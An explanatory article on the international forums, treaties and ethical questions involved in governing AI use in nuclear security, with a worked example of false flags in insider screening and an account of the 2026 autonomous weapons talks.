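# International Forums for Ethical and Regulatory Rules on AI in Nuclear Security

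## Nuclear security and the kinds of rules a forum can make

International forums on artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear security are the meetings, committees and treaty processes in which governments, regulators, AI companies and independent experts discuss the use of AI around nuclear material and facilities and try to agree on rules for it. Much of this work is done through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and works to prevent its misuse. Talks on AI and nuclear weapons take place in other forums, with different participants. Anyone who convenes a forum on AI in nuclear security or judges its results needs to know which subjects its mandate covers and what legal force its texts can have.

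### Security, safety, safeguards and command

The IAEA's glossary defines nuclear security as the prevention and detection of, and response to, "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve or target nuclear material, other radioactive material, or the facilities and activities connected with them. An older definition, still on the IAEA's website, lists theft, sabotage, unauthorized access and illegal transfer among these acts. Stealing a radioactive source from a lorry is a nuclear security case even if nobody could build a nuclear bomb from it. The IAEA keeps a database of incidents involving radioactive material outside regulatory control. According to Environment Africa Magazine (2026), 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024. Late reporting explains the increase, and most incidents have no link to trafficking or malice.

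Nuclear safety means keeping a plant in proper operating condition, preventing accidents and limiting the harm when one happens. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is the standard example. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that no exact line separates safety from security, since safety deals with harm from radiation whatever the cause. Software makes the distinction even harder, because a false reading from a reactor's control program may be the result of a programmer's carelessness or an intruder's interference, and the operator may not know which for weeks.

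Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, so the possible wrongdoer is the government itself. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept these checks (Hiroshima for Peace). The agency's Director General told its Board of Governors that the IAEA had stopped all its field verification work in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

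Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) lists four functions of the American system: detect and characterise an attack, convene the President and senior advisers, carry an authenticated order to the forces, and keep control of the surviving forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes one estimate that the system has 250 separate pieces of equipment on the ground, in the air and in space. Its attack-warning network compares two independent kinds of data, such as radar and infrared satellite readings, before officers tell the President that missiles are coming.

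The press and many policy papers call all of these "nuclear security", and legislators mix the terms too. In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", by which it meant how weapons function, how orders are verified and the requirement for positive human action before a launch. At the IAEA, "safeguards" means checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

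The confusion matters because which forum is competent depends on the subject. Suppose a company sells one image-recognition program to four customers. A power plant uses it to match faces to passes at the gate. This is a matter of nuclear security, which the national regulator decides on and for which it can consult IAEA guidance. A second plant uses the program to look for cracks in pipes, which is a matter of safety. The IAEA's inspectors use it to sort pictures from their surveillance cameras, under safeguards agreements. An air force uses it to search satellite images for missile launches. The IAEA's security guidance does not apply to this last use, because the agency's member states have limited it to civil material. The joint glossary of the P5 (2022), the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises, also covers arms control and disarmament in one chapter and nuclear safety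 and security in another.

### Machine learning and frontier AI models

Most current AI uses machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that with machine learning, the programmer specifies the desired output and supplies data, and the machine develops its own rules. Those rules are a very large set of numbers, which an inspector cannot read line by line. Some systems predict or classify, for example by recognising a face. Generative systems use learned probabilities to produce new text, images or computer code, and their output may be false.

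A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. It can write software, summarise a regulation and answer questions about physics, and its developer may not have had nuclear work in mind. Nuclear regulators license plant operators and carriers of nuclear material. The companies that build frontier models usually hold no nuclear licence, so the rules for operators may not apply to them.

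### What national responsibility leaves to international bodies

Every forum on nuclear security is constrained by the principle that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with the State". Member states agreed to that wording in the IAEA's *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, the top-level guidance document of 2013. They had put nearly the same words into a treaty in 2005, and they used them twice in the 2024 resolution on nuclear security adopted by the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states. States keep this responsibility because security plans describe guards, barriers and response times, and sharing them widely would help attackers.

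Nilsson, who directed the IAEA's nuclear security office from 2002 to 2011, points out that the agency carries out verification in safeguards, but in nuclear security it only provides services that states request. It has no general right to enter a plant to test the AI software in the operator's cameras, and it cannot order the operator to switch that software off.

States accept in the same 2013 document that one country's nuclear security may depend on how well other countries handle theirs, because stolen material and radiation from a sabotaged reactor cross borders. International bodies therefore support states by writing common guidance, training staff, helping governments draft laws, sending expert teams when invited, passing on warnings of theft, and paying for research that a single regulator could not organise. The IAEA's new research projects include one on the computer security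 of AI applications in nuclear technology (IAEA, 2025). Such work can inform national rules, which governments still have to make themselves.

### From a chair's summary to a treaty

Forums produce texts that differ widely in force. The order below, from weakest to strongest, is approximate because governments and companies can strengthen a weak text by writing it into a law or contract.

A chair's summary records what the chair took from the discussion and binds no one, including the states that took part. The IAEA's international conference on nuclear security ended this way in May 2024, when the participating states could not agree on a ministerial declaration and the two Co-Presidents issued a statement on their own responsibility. Member states recorded this in *Nuclear Security* (2024), the IAEA General Conference resolution of that September.

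Participants adopt a joint statement themselves, and so take on a political commitment. Other governments can press them to honor it, but no court can enforce it. The conferences of 2013, 2016 and 2020 all produced ministerial declarations of this kind. Such statements normally need consensus, meaning adoption without a formal objection, so a single state can block them.

The General Conference's resolutions are also statements by member states, and they set priorities for the IAEA's staff. At the September 2026 session, member states agreed on none of the five usual resolutions, according to a message from Russia's mission in Vienna that appears in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The mission said these resolutions normally cover nuclear security, among other subjects.

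Principles are meant to last longer than a statement about one meeting. They describe in general terms how governments or companies should behave, and usually impose no legal duty. The nuclear example is the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which is written for states. The General Conference describes it as voluntary and "non-legally-binding". An ethical framework for AI would most likely take this form. The weakness of principles is that two governments can endorse the same one and do quite different things under it.

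Technical guidance provides the detail that principles leave out. Most of it is in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series, which the agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2019) describes as international consensus guidance. The series runs from a single document of fundamentals through recommendations and implementing guides to technical manuals. By April 2025 it had reached 48 publications, three of them on computer security. Nilsson found that nothing in the series yet addressed AI directly. The guidance binds no state, and in the 2024 resolution member states agreed to use it "at their national discretion". It can still gain force through export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, requires in its guidelines that buyers protect nuclear material according to IAEA recommendations, and many states have made those guidelines a condition of their export licences.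 A company that wants to ship nuclear equipment from one of those states then has to satisfy the IAEA recommendations.

An industry standard is written for manufacturers and service companies. Compliance is voluntary unless a customer writes the standard into a contract or a regulator writes it into a licence. Unlike guidance, a standard provides for an outside check, because an accredited test house can certify that a product or company meets it. Electropedia's *nuclear security* (2014) entry records that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, adapted the IAEA's definition of nuclear security for its vocabulary of nuclear power plants. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization have jointly published standards on AI, including one on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. These apply to any industry,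 so a nuclear buyer would have to decide whether they are strict enough for a plant.

National regulation binds operators, and the regulator can enforce it, but no international forum can issue it. A forum can at most agree on what national rules should contain, and a treaty can oblige governments to have them. For example, when Mongolia joined the 2005 Amendment to the main nuclear security treaty in April 2025, it accepted a duty to maintain a law and a regulator for the physical protection of nuclear material in domestic use and of nuclear facilities. Under one of the Amendment's principles, that national system should include licensing, inspection, and effective sanctions.

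A treaty binds only the states that join it, takes a long time to make, and is written in general terms. An operator who wants to know how often to retest a face-recognition system will not find the answer in a treaty and would do better with a non-binding technical manual. Because AI products change within months, non-binding guidance is sometimes more useful than a treaty.

### The existing treaties

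The central treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (the Physical Protection Convention), which states adopted in 1979 and which entered into force in 1987. The Convention and its Amendment contain the only legally binding international undertakings on the physical protection of civil nuclear material and facilities, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*. In its original form, the Convention obliges parties to protect nuclear material during international transport, criminalize theft and similar acts, and help one another recover stolen material.

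The treaty text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), comes close to addressing automation in an annex that sets levels of protection for material stored during international transport. For the middle category, parties may rely on constant surveillance "by guards or electronic devices". The highest category, which includes two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium, requires guards in close communication with response forces. The drafters were thinking of alarms and cameras. Their wording nevertheless leaves room for an AI system to watch over material in the middle category, though it seems to require human guards for the highest.

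Parties adopted the Amendment in July 2005, and it entered into force in May 2016, a month after two thirds of them had ratified it. It extends the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport, and it adds sabotage to the list of crimes. It also sets out twelve Fundamental Principles, which parties must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Under these principles, the operator has prime responsibility for protection, the state bases its measures on a current threat evaluation, and an attacker should have to defeat several layers of defence. The treaty does not cover material that a state keeps for military purposes.

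By July 2025 the Convention had 165 parties, of which 138 had also joined the Amendment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists thirty of those 138 as having a working nuclear power plant, including the United States, Russia, China and India. The parties to the Amendment plan to hold their second conference in April 2027.

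The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, also of 2005, is a criminal-law treaty. It covers all radioactive material, including military material, and obliges parties to prosecute or extradite people who possess or use it with intent to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. It expressly does not address whether a state may lawfully use nuclear weapons. One article, which could affect AI companies, requires parties to take practicable measures to prohibit illegal activities by groups or organisations that "knowingly provide technical assistance or information" for these crimes. A company would be unlikely to meet the "knowingly" condition if its model answered a terrorist's question without anyone at the company noticing.

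The United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution therefore binds every UN member without ratification, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such efforts, account for related material, and protect it effectively.

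None of these instruments was written with AI in mind. The Physical Protection Convention and its Amendment also have no specific rules on computer security and name no particular threat. Nilsson regards this generality as an advantage. She argues that because states must evaluate the current threat and assure the quality of their protection, they have to consider both attackers who use AI and the AI in their own equipment. Her argument that this duty exists is persuasive, but the general wording leaves each government to decide what counts as adequate testing or human supervision. It is for the states to decide whether that calls for an amendment.

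## Setting the agenda: uses of AI at nuclear facilities and the ethical questions they raise

Organizers of a forum on AI in nuclear security have to turn a broad subject into questions that participants can settle. Cameras that alert guards and programs that score employees for trustworthiness both use AI, but they need different rules because their errors harm different people. For each use, participants have to decide whether it is acceptable, how much the software may do before a person steps in, what test results an operator must show the regulator, and who is responsible for mistakes.

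Most nuclear plants have yet to buy AI equipment. AI in nuclear infrastructure so far does mainly administrative work, according to The International Risk Podcast, which interviewed the nuclear security researcher Sarah Case Lackner. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Lackner and Zarka, 2026) draws on an October 2025 workshop with 20 experts. Lackner and Zarka expect that adding AI and networked sensors to an existing plant will be harder and more expensive than designing them into a new one. However, new plants take so long to build that their digital systems may be out of date when they open. Rules for new plants therefore have to reach designers and buyers years before the first inspection.

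### Five uses and the rules they lack

Video surveillance is the simplest case. Software can watch every camera at once without tiring, and alert a guard to a person at the fence or an abandoned bag. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, surveyed 15 experts at US national laboratories, and most of them made physical security monitoring a priority. The typical failure is the false alarm, and guards who receive too many start to ignore them. One of the experts had tested commercial products against simulated intrusions, and warned that comparing their detection and false-alarm rates takes a careful method. Regulators lack a common test that stages the same intrusions in darkness and bad weather and reports both error rates. The experts wanted the US office that commissioned the survey to help develop test methods but not to certify products,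 because setting requirements is the job of each state's own authority.

At an access gate, the software usually makes the decision itself. It compares a face or fingerprint with a stored record and opens the door if they match, faster and more consistently than a guard checking passes. It may also reject some groups of people more often than others, and Nilsson warns that intruders could use generative AI to produce false biometric data. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) advises operators to suspend a system if tests reveal unequal performance. It doesn't say how large the difference must be, although error rates will almost always differ at least slightly between groups. A usable rule would need to set a threshold and specify how guards identify people when the reader fails.

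Detecting intrusions into computer networks is harder, because nuclear plants have few recorded attacks for software to learn from. The IAEA's report on its 2021 meeting about AI, *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Nuclear Applications, Science, and Technology* (Brown, 2022), describes two methods that can work without such records. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns a compressed description of normal network traffic and can then flag traffic that does not fit it. A Kalman filter predicts the next state of a physical process, such as the pressure in a pipe, and a gap between the prediction and the measurement may indicate an attack. Combining the two gives stronger evidence than either alone. Unusual maintenance can trigger false alarms in both, and an attacker who corrupts the training data may cause the software to classify an attack as normal.

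A forum would have to decide who may retrain such software and whether it may cut a connection without human approval. A starting point is Lackner and Zarka's principle that designers should leave digital systems no opportunity to affect fundamental safety functions. Under that principle, the software could isolate an office computer but would have no way to interfere with the reactor's shutdown system.

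The case for monitoring staff rests on past incidents. Baweja, Barr and Murphy quote an earlier finding that insiders committed or assisted virtually all the nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known. Monitoring software compares a person's badge records, logins and file downloads with the usual pattern. Many of the laboratory experts ranked this use highly. They cited the 2014 sabotage of Belgium's Doel 4 reactor, where someone drained the turbine's lubricating oil, as evidence that badge data and camera footage are not enough. The software's typical error is to flag an innocent person, for example by classifying a cultural habit or a neurodivergent person's behaviour as abnormal.

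Baweja and colleagues conclude that AI "should not be used for prediction of insider threat", because cases are rare, data are sparse and false accusations do severe damage. Yet they also provide a checklist for software that gives each employee a risk score, while warning that its performance may be an insurmountable obstacle. Because a risk score is hard to distinguish from a prediction, a rule is still needed to define where information for a human evaluator ends and prediction begins. A forum could, for instance, allow software that reports a specific event, such as a login at an unusual hour, but prohibit software that scores the person.

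Threat assessment takes place largely in government offices. In many states, several agencies contribute to a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a facility must be able to defeat. AI could help these agencies search more reports and find connections, including signs that attackers are using AI. Nilsson points out that false data would compromise the whole estimate, and that predictions become unreliable when police and intelligence services withhold relevant data. Some of the laboratory experts thought language models could summarise incident reports, but one saw no clear use for them and another warned against models from a potentially hostile country. An error at this stage could lead every plant in a country to prepare for the wrong attack. States would need a rule requiring analysts to authenticate their sources and mark passages that a model wrote or summarised.

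### Ethical work from 2021 to 2025

The IAEA's October 2021 technical meeting included a working group on ethics. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, wrote up its conclusions in the 2022 report with Behnam Taebi of Delft University of Technology and an IAEA official. They proposed a new field, the Ethics of Nuclear and AI Technologies, because both technologies combine large benefits with risks of serious harm. They wanted the field to go beyond yes-or-no verdicts and influence how engineers design systems from the start, but accepted that one may still ask whether the two technologies should never be combined in some situations. The group called for meaningful human control and found that combining the technologies complicates responsibility for harm. It asked the IAEA to support training for practitioners, guidelines, impact assessment methods, and an observatory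 run jointly with the Human Rights Council.

The group's conclusions are of limited use for nuclear security. Its examples came from reactor control, medicine and radiation monitoring after an accident, and none concerned theft, sabotage or the surveillance of staff. The report's separate chapter on security mentions ethical and privacy concerns only briefly. The twelve group members named in the report came from nine countries, which did not include the United States, Russia, China or France.

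Ruttkamp-Bloem filled part of the gap in February 2024, at a World Institute for Nuclear Security workshop for security professionals and AI experts. In her presentation, *AI Policy and Ethical Issues in Industry* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2024), she applied the earlier work to facial recognition and insider monitoring. She argued that AI should support human decisions and not replace human expertise. She warned that software trained only on past safe activity may miss a new kind of threat. She proposed six headings for an ethics of AI in nuclear security: privacy, robustness, accuracy and fairness, transparency and explainability, responsibility, and collaboration among all the groups affected. These headings would serve well as a draft agenda, though they are not yet rules. She closed with open questions, including who decides when a human must approve a machine's action.

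In *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, Murphy and Barr described a hypothetical AI system, set in 2031, that would trace vehicles in satellite video and search public records and social media for signs of undeclared nuclear work. In September 2022 they asked 15 participants to choose suitable requirements for it from a certification scheme of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The scheme covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, and specifies evidence and measurements for each requirement. Participants sorted the requirements by whether they would be useful to the IAEA or reassuring to member states. The participants expected states to fear false accusations of non-compliance and to ask what happens to their data. Many had never thought about how to retire an AI system safely, but agreed that the IAEA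 should plan for it.

All 15 participants came from the US Department of Energy's programmes, so they were guessing at what would reassure other governments. The method would still transfer to nuclear security, where employees would take the place of states that fear false accusation. Employees would need more protection than states because they have no diplomats to defend them.

By 2025 the work had become more practical. Baweja, Barr and Murphy took seven principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, including accountability, fairness and privacy, and turned each into a procedure for six kinds of security system. Operators could use these checklists immediately, but they come from one country's laboratory and have no international standing. Verma and Williams renewed the call for a global observatory in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025),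 this time to anticipate problems before AI is widely used.

### The ethical questions

The operator, which has prime responsibility under the Amendment to the Physical Protection Convention, is answerable to the regulator for a machine's error, even if it can sue the supplier over faulty software. Within the company, Baweja and colleagues recommend a written policy on who may act on a system's output, with more documentation as the risk score rises. This works for staff screening, where there is time to think, but less well for gates and patrol robots. Lackner and Zarka acknowledge that human control, though essential, may be imperfect when a response must be rapid. A guard with two seconds to override a locked door has almost no time to decide. In such cases, it would be fairer to hold the manager who approved the settings and tests responsible.

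National law partly determines how far operators may monitor staff, so a forum cannot assume that the same monitoring is lawful in every member state. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an operator may not begin a background investigation without the person's informed and signed consent. Consent is weak protection when refusing means losing the job, and continuous monitoring collects far more than a background check. Fatigue detectors, for example, may record heart rate, breathing and eye movements, from which an employer could infer an illness. Baweja and colleagues advise operators to collect only what security requires and to keep health data out of personnel files. Ruttkamp-Bloem noted that the European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition. The ban applies to workplaces and schools but exempts medical and safety uses, so an operator might still defend a camera that detects drowsiness.

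Human reviewers have biases of their own, so they may not correct biased recognition software, though they are often expected to. HSToday's *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Nuclear Security Culture* argues that American facilities have had a fixed image of what a threat looks like for decades, and that individual biases can affect who gets reported. Software trained on those reports would learn the same image, and a reviewer who shares it would confirm the result. Baweja and colleagues therefore recommend review by several people of different backgrounds, as well as testing the software's accuracy for each group.

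Over-reliance on automated advice has a precedent in the polygraph, which the US Energy Department used to screen laboratory staff. Stephen Fienberg, who chaired a scientific review of the method, told reporters that overconfidence in it could lead to neglect of other precautions, such as periodic security reviews (reported by CBS News). Baweja and colleagues propose that facilities keep using their older methods of observation and test them in regular exercises. This would offset part of the saving that made the software attractive. Lackner and Zarka want operators to include such security costs when they decide whether AI is worth buying.

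Explainability means that a person can find out why the software produced a particular result. Investigators need this to check an alert, and employees who are flagged need it to respond. It also matters in court, where an expert witness on the origin of seized nuclear material must explain the analysis to a judge. Baweja and colleagues ask that each alert list the observed behaviour separately from what the algorithm inferred. But a precise explanation also teaches a malicious insider how to avoid the next alert.

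Secrecy also conflicts with public accountability. The ethics group of 2021 wanted dialogue with everyone affected, but a plant cannot publish its camera positions or alarm settings. It could reasonably publish each system's existence and purpose, the kinds of data it uses and the number of complaints upheld. An independent auditor with a security clearance could examine the error rates and settings and report to the regulator. The forum would have to agree on who appoints the auditor, since an operator would have an interest in choosing a lenient one.

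### A hypothetical screening of 5,000 staff

In a hypothetical example, an operator screens 5,000 employees, one of whom is planning a theft. The software catches 90% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. The security office would receive a list of about 50 innocent employees and, probably, the thief. Fewer than 2% of the people on the list would be threats, even though the software sounds accurate, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the thief would not be on it.

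The result depends heavily on how rare threats are and whom the operator screens:

| Hypothetical case | Innocent people flagged | Threats caught, on average | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, 1 threat | 50 | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| Same staff, but only 0.1% of the innocent wrongly flagged | 5 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Only the 500 staff with the most sensitive access, 1 threat among them | 5 | 0.9 | 15% |
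| 5,000 staff, 50 of whom count as threats under a broad definition | 50 | 45 | 48% |

The last row shows how a supplier can make a product look better by widening the definition of a threat. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), written for the US defence industry, cites a survey in which 83% of organisations had suffered an insider attack within a year. That figure presumably includes many incidents far less serious than nuclear theft or sabotage. A forum should require suppliers to state what they counted as a threat.

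Governments have faced this problem before, with polygraph screening. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that officials who screen for rare threats may have to choose between stalling the careers of many loyal employees and paying for lengthy investigations. In September 2003, the Energy Department's deputy secretary recommended cutting the number of people subject to screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). Screening fewer people spares most innocent employees, but it can help find a threat only if that person is still screened.

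Since about 98% of flags are wrong, no one should ever lose access or employment because of a flag alone. A named official should decide, and only after finding evidence that does not come from the software. American access rules already contain much of this. Under one rule in the eCFR, only designated reviewing officials may decide on unescorted access, and the employee may correct and explain the information before a final adverse decision. Another, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires operators to tell people why they were refused and to review the decision on request. Regulators could explicitly extend these rights to AI flags.

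The operator should also record each flag, along with the software version and settings, the behaviour that triggered the flag, and the official's decision and reasons. Without these records, nobody can find out whether the real rate of false flags is 1% or 5%, or whether one group of employees receives most of them. The operator needs to protect the records, because a leaked list of 50 innocent people under suspicion could ruin careers. Once an inquiry clears someone, the flag should stay out of their personnel file.

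A security manager would object that the 2% figure understates the flag's value. Before the screening, each employee had a 1-in-5,000 chance of being the thief. A flagged employee has about a 1-in-57 chance, nearly ninety times higher, and no responsible manager would ignore that when nuclear material is at stake. The manager would add that telling suspects about the flag warns the guilty one, and that 50 two-day inquiries take 100 working days.

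The first two objections justify quick and discreet precautions, such as requiring a second person to be present when a flagged employee handles nuclear material, but not dismissal. The forum would need to set a time limit on these precautions, or a temporary restriction could become a punishment without appeal. The American right to respond applies before a final adverse decision, not at the moment of the flag, so it does not prevent a confidential first inquiry. The objection about the cost of inquiries is sound, and an operator that cannot afford to investigate 50 people properly should screen fewer people or not use the software.

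## Choosing the kind of forum and who takes part

A convener who wants a rule on how often operators must retest face-recognition software has to choose who should agree on it. A forum's membership and how it makes decisions limit how strict the rule can be and how many countries it covers.

### Seven kinds of forum

| Kind of forum | Members | Decision rule | Confidentiality | Speed | Strongest output |
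|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body open to all states | Every state that belongs to the organisation | Usually consensus, with a majority vote as fallback | Low | One main session a year | Resolution, which can create a new body or start treaty talks |
| Treaty conference | States that have joined the treaty | Consensus or a large majority, depending on the treaty | Public sessions, closed drafting | Years, sometimes decades | Binding amendment or protocol |
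| Expert committee | Specialists, independent or sent by governments | Broad agreement | Closed drafting, public report | Months to years | Scientific assessment or technical guidance |
| Summit of invited states | Governments the host chooses | Signature by the willing | Private talks, public texts | Months | Political commitments and national pledges |
| Small group of regulators | A few national authorities | Agreement of all members | High | Months to a few years | Common approach that each can write into licences |
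| Talks between rivals | Two or a few governments | Agreement of each side | Very high | Unpredictable | Agreement between the parties, which may be binding |
| Meeting run by a non-governmental body | Invited individuals | None needed | High, if nobody may quote a speaker by name | Weeks to months | Report or draft that others may adopt |

Most UN General Assembly resolutions need only a simple majority. Sponsors still seek consensus, because resolutions are mostly recommendations and a government that voted against one is unlikely to follow it. The IAEA's General Conference faces the same difficulty with its yearly resolutions.

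A treaty conference can produce binding law, but slowly. Under the Physical Protection Convention, two thirds of all parties, or about 110 states, can adopt an amendment. The 2005 Amendment took almost eleven years after its adoption to enter into force.

Expert committees differ in whom their members answer to. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and can therefore publish findings their governments dislike. Experts who represent governments usually work under instructions, which makes their reports more cautious but easier for governments to accept.

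The host of a summit can leave out a government that is likely to obstruct. The governments that attend can sign different texts, as groups of willing governments did at the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016. A summit's most durable result may be an expert process. The states at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of scientific reports. According to the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, and the independent experts kept full discretion over the content.

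Regulators in a small group have an advantage over diplomats because each can apply what the group agrees at home without waiting for a treaty. Rivals can also make concessions in private that neither would make in public. In October 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* described a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents", alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's universal processes. Everyone else has to accept the consequences of such a deal without having had a say in it.

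People speak more freely at a meeting run by a non-governmental body because it binds no one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) recommends regular informal meetings of this kind between AI developers and nuclear security experts, without attributing remarks to speakers. For the results to go beyond a report, the organiser has to find a government or regulator to take them up.

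### Breadth against strictness

Suppose five states discuss how often operators should retest face-recognition software. State A would accept a rule as strict as every three months, B every six months, C every year and D every two years. E rejects any fixed interval. Under consensus, E would block any interval, so the text cannot contain one. By majority vote, A, B and C can adopt a one-year rule against the wishes of D and E. If only willing states sign, A and B can agree on six months, but the other three are not covered.

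The best outcome for protecting material depends on who holds it. If most of the plutonium is in E, the six-month rule achieves little. Thieves can look for the worst-guarded site, so for basic protection a modest rule in all five countries may prevent more thefts than a strict rule in two. A strict rule is more useful when the method is new, because A and B could work out how to test the software and publish their error rates, and the other countries could then adopt a rule based on those results.

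A forum can combine the two, with a general text that everyone accepts and a stricter annex for those that want it. E may object to the annex as well, since governments often fear that they will later be expected to follow a voluntary standard. If it does, the convener has to decide whether to publish the annex outside the forum.

### What consensus cost the autonomous weapons talks

States discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's 128 parties make decisions by consensus. Before the treaty's conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

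Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text changed over the week. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that was disappointed by the outcome, but his account is specific. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, the usual mark for disputed wording. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were removed by half past three. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

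A group of government experts will report back in 2028, and the eventual rules may be binding or optional. Other governments besides Russia wanted this outcome. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines and that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. When decisions require consensus, governments that share an objection can let one state take the blame, so outsiders cannot tell how many would have voted no.

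Some negotiators defended the compromise, telling NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that it was better than nothing and showed the UN's disarmament process could still function. The military powers whose weapons matter most do remain in the talks, and they also keep their veto for 2028.

The proposal would probably have passed by majority vote, but states that lose such a vote can stay outside the resulting treaty. In the 1990s, governments dissatisfied with this same Convention negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside it, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the ban. These three countries run well over a third of the world's power reactors. An AI rule for nuclear plants that all three rejected would not cover those reactors, and the dispute might also make the three less willing to share warnings of theft.

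A vote is a poor way to settle rules that need the cooperation of the states holding most of the nuclear material. Voting makes more sense for starting a study or stating a principle, which the majority can do without the others.

The conference's first dispute was over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia kept observers out, including the European Union, and delegates had to continue informally. AI companies and research institutes would normally attend an intergovernmental nuclear forum as observers. Its organisers should settle observers' status before the opening day, or one state could exclude the only participants who have trained a frontier model.

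### What each participant brings and wants

Foreign ministries can commit a state politically, and they want to avoid precedents that could be used against them in other talks. Their delegates depend on instructions. In Geneva, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions allowing him to accept negotiations. If a draft reaches capitals only days before a meeting, any reluctant government can make the same excuse.

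Regulators know what an inspector can check, and will have to enforce whatever the forum agrees on. They tend to want testable requirements that do not commit them to one product. Operators can say what a measure costs and how it would affect work at the gate or in the control room. They prefer rules that will not change after they have bought the equipment. They also have good reason to hide their weaknesses, including the false-alarm rates a forum most needs to see.

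Police and intelligence services know most about attackers, but may be unwilling to put that knowledge in a shared document. A closed briefing for cleared participants is often the most a convener can get. If the services are absent from the drafting, the other participants may prepare for attackers they have only imagined.

AI developers understand what their models can do and can restrict some uses. They want the same rules in every market and protection for trade secrets. Case Lackner and Kara argue that neither developers nor nuclear experts should write risk scenarios alone. Few people know both fields well, so developers may misunderstand how a plant works, and nuclear experts may overestimate or underestimate what the models can do.

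Case Lackner and Kara also conclude that responsibility should be shared, but that most of it will fall on the nuclear side. This conclusion is convenient for the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body that funded the workshops behind their paper, but their reasoning is sound regardless of the funding. Nuclear facilities differ and keep their defences secret, so a developer cannot foresee every misuse of its model. Regulators and operators have to assume that attackers will use capable models.

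Standards bodies can turn an agreed aim into a test that a laboratory can repeat. Because they want companies to adopt their standards, manufacturers have considerable influence over the content. Researchers can measure error rates independently if they have data and are free to publish, but operators are wary of both. Civil society groups and trade unions can speak for monitored employees and people who live near a plant. They press for openness and a way to complain, and without them the forum may treat privacy as a minor legal matter.

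Several of these groups sell something or have to defend their own record, so the forum needs rules on conflicts of interest. The UN's scientific panel offers a model. The General Assembly's resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. It also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

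### Who is usually missing

Many developing countries attend the large UN meetings but not the smaller ones where experts write the text, partly because of travel costs and a shortage of specialists. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

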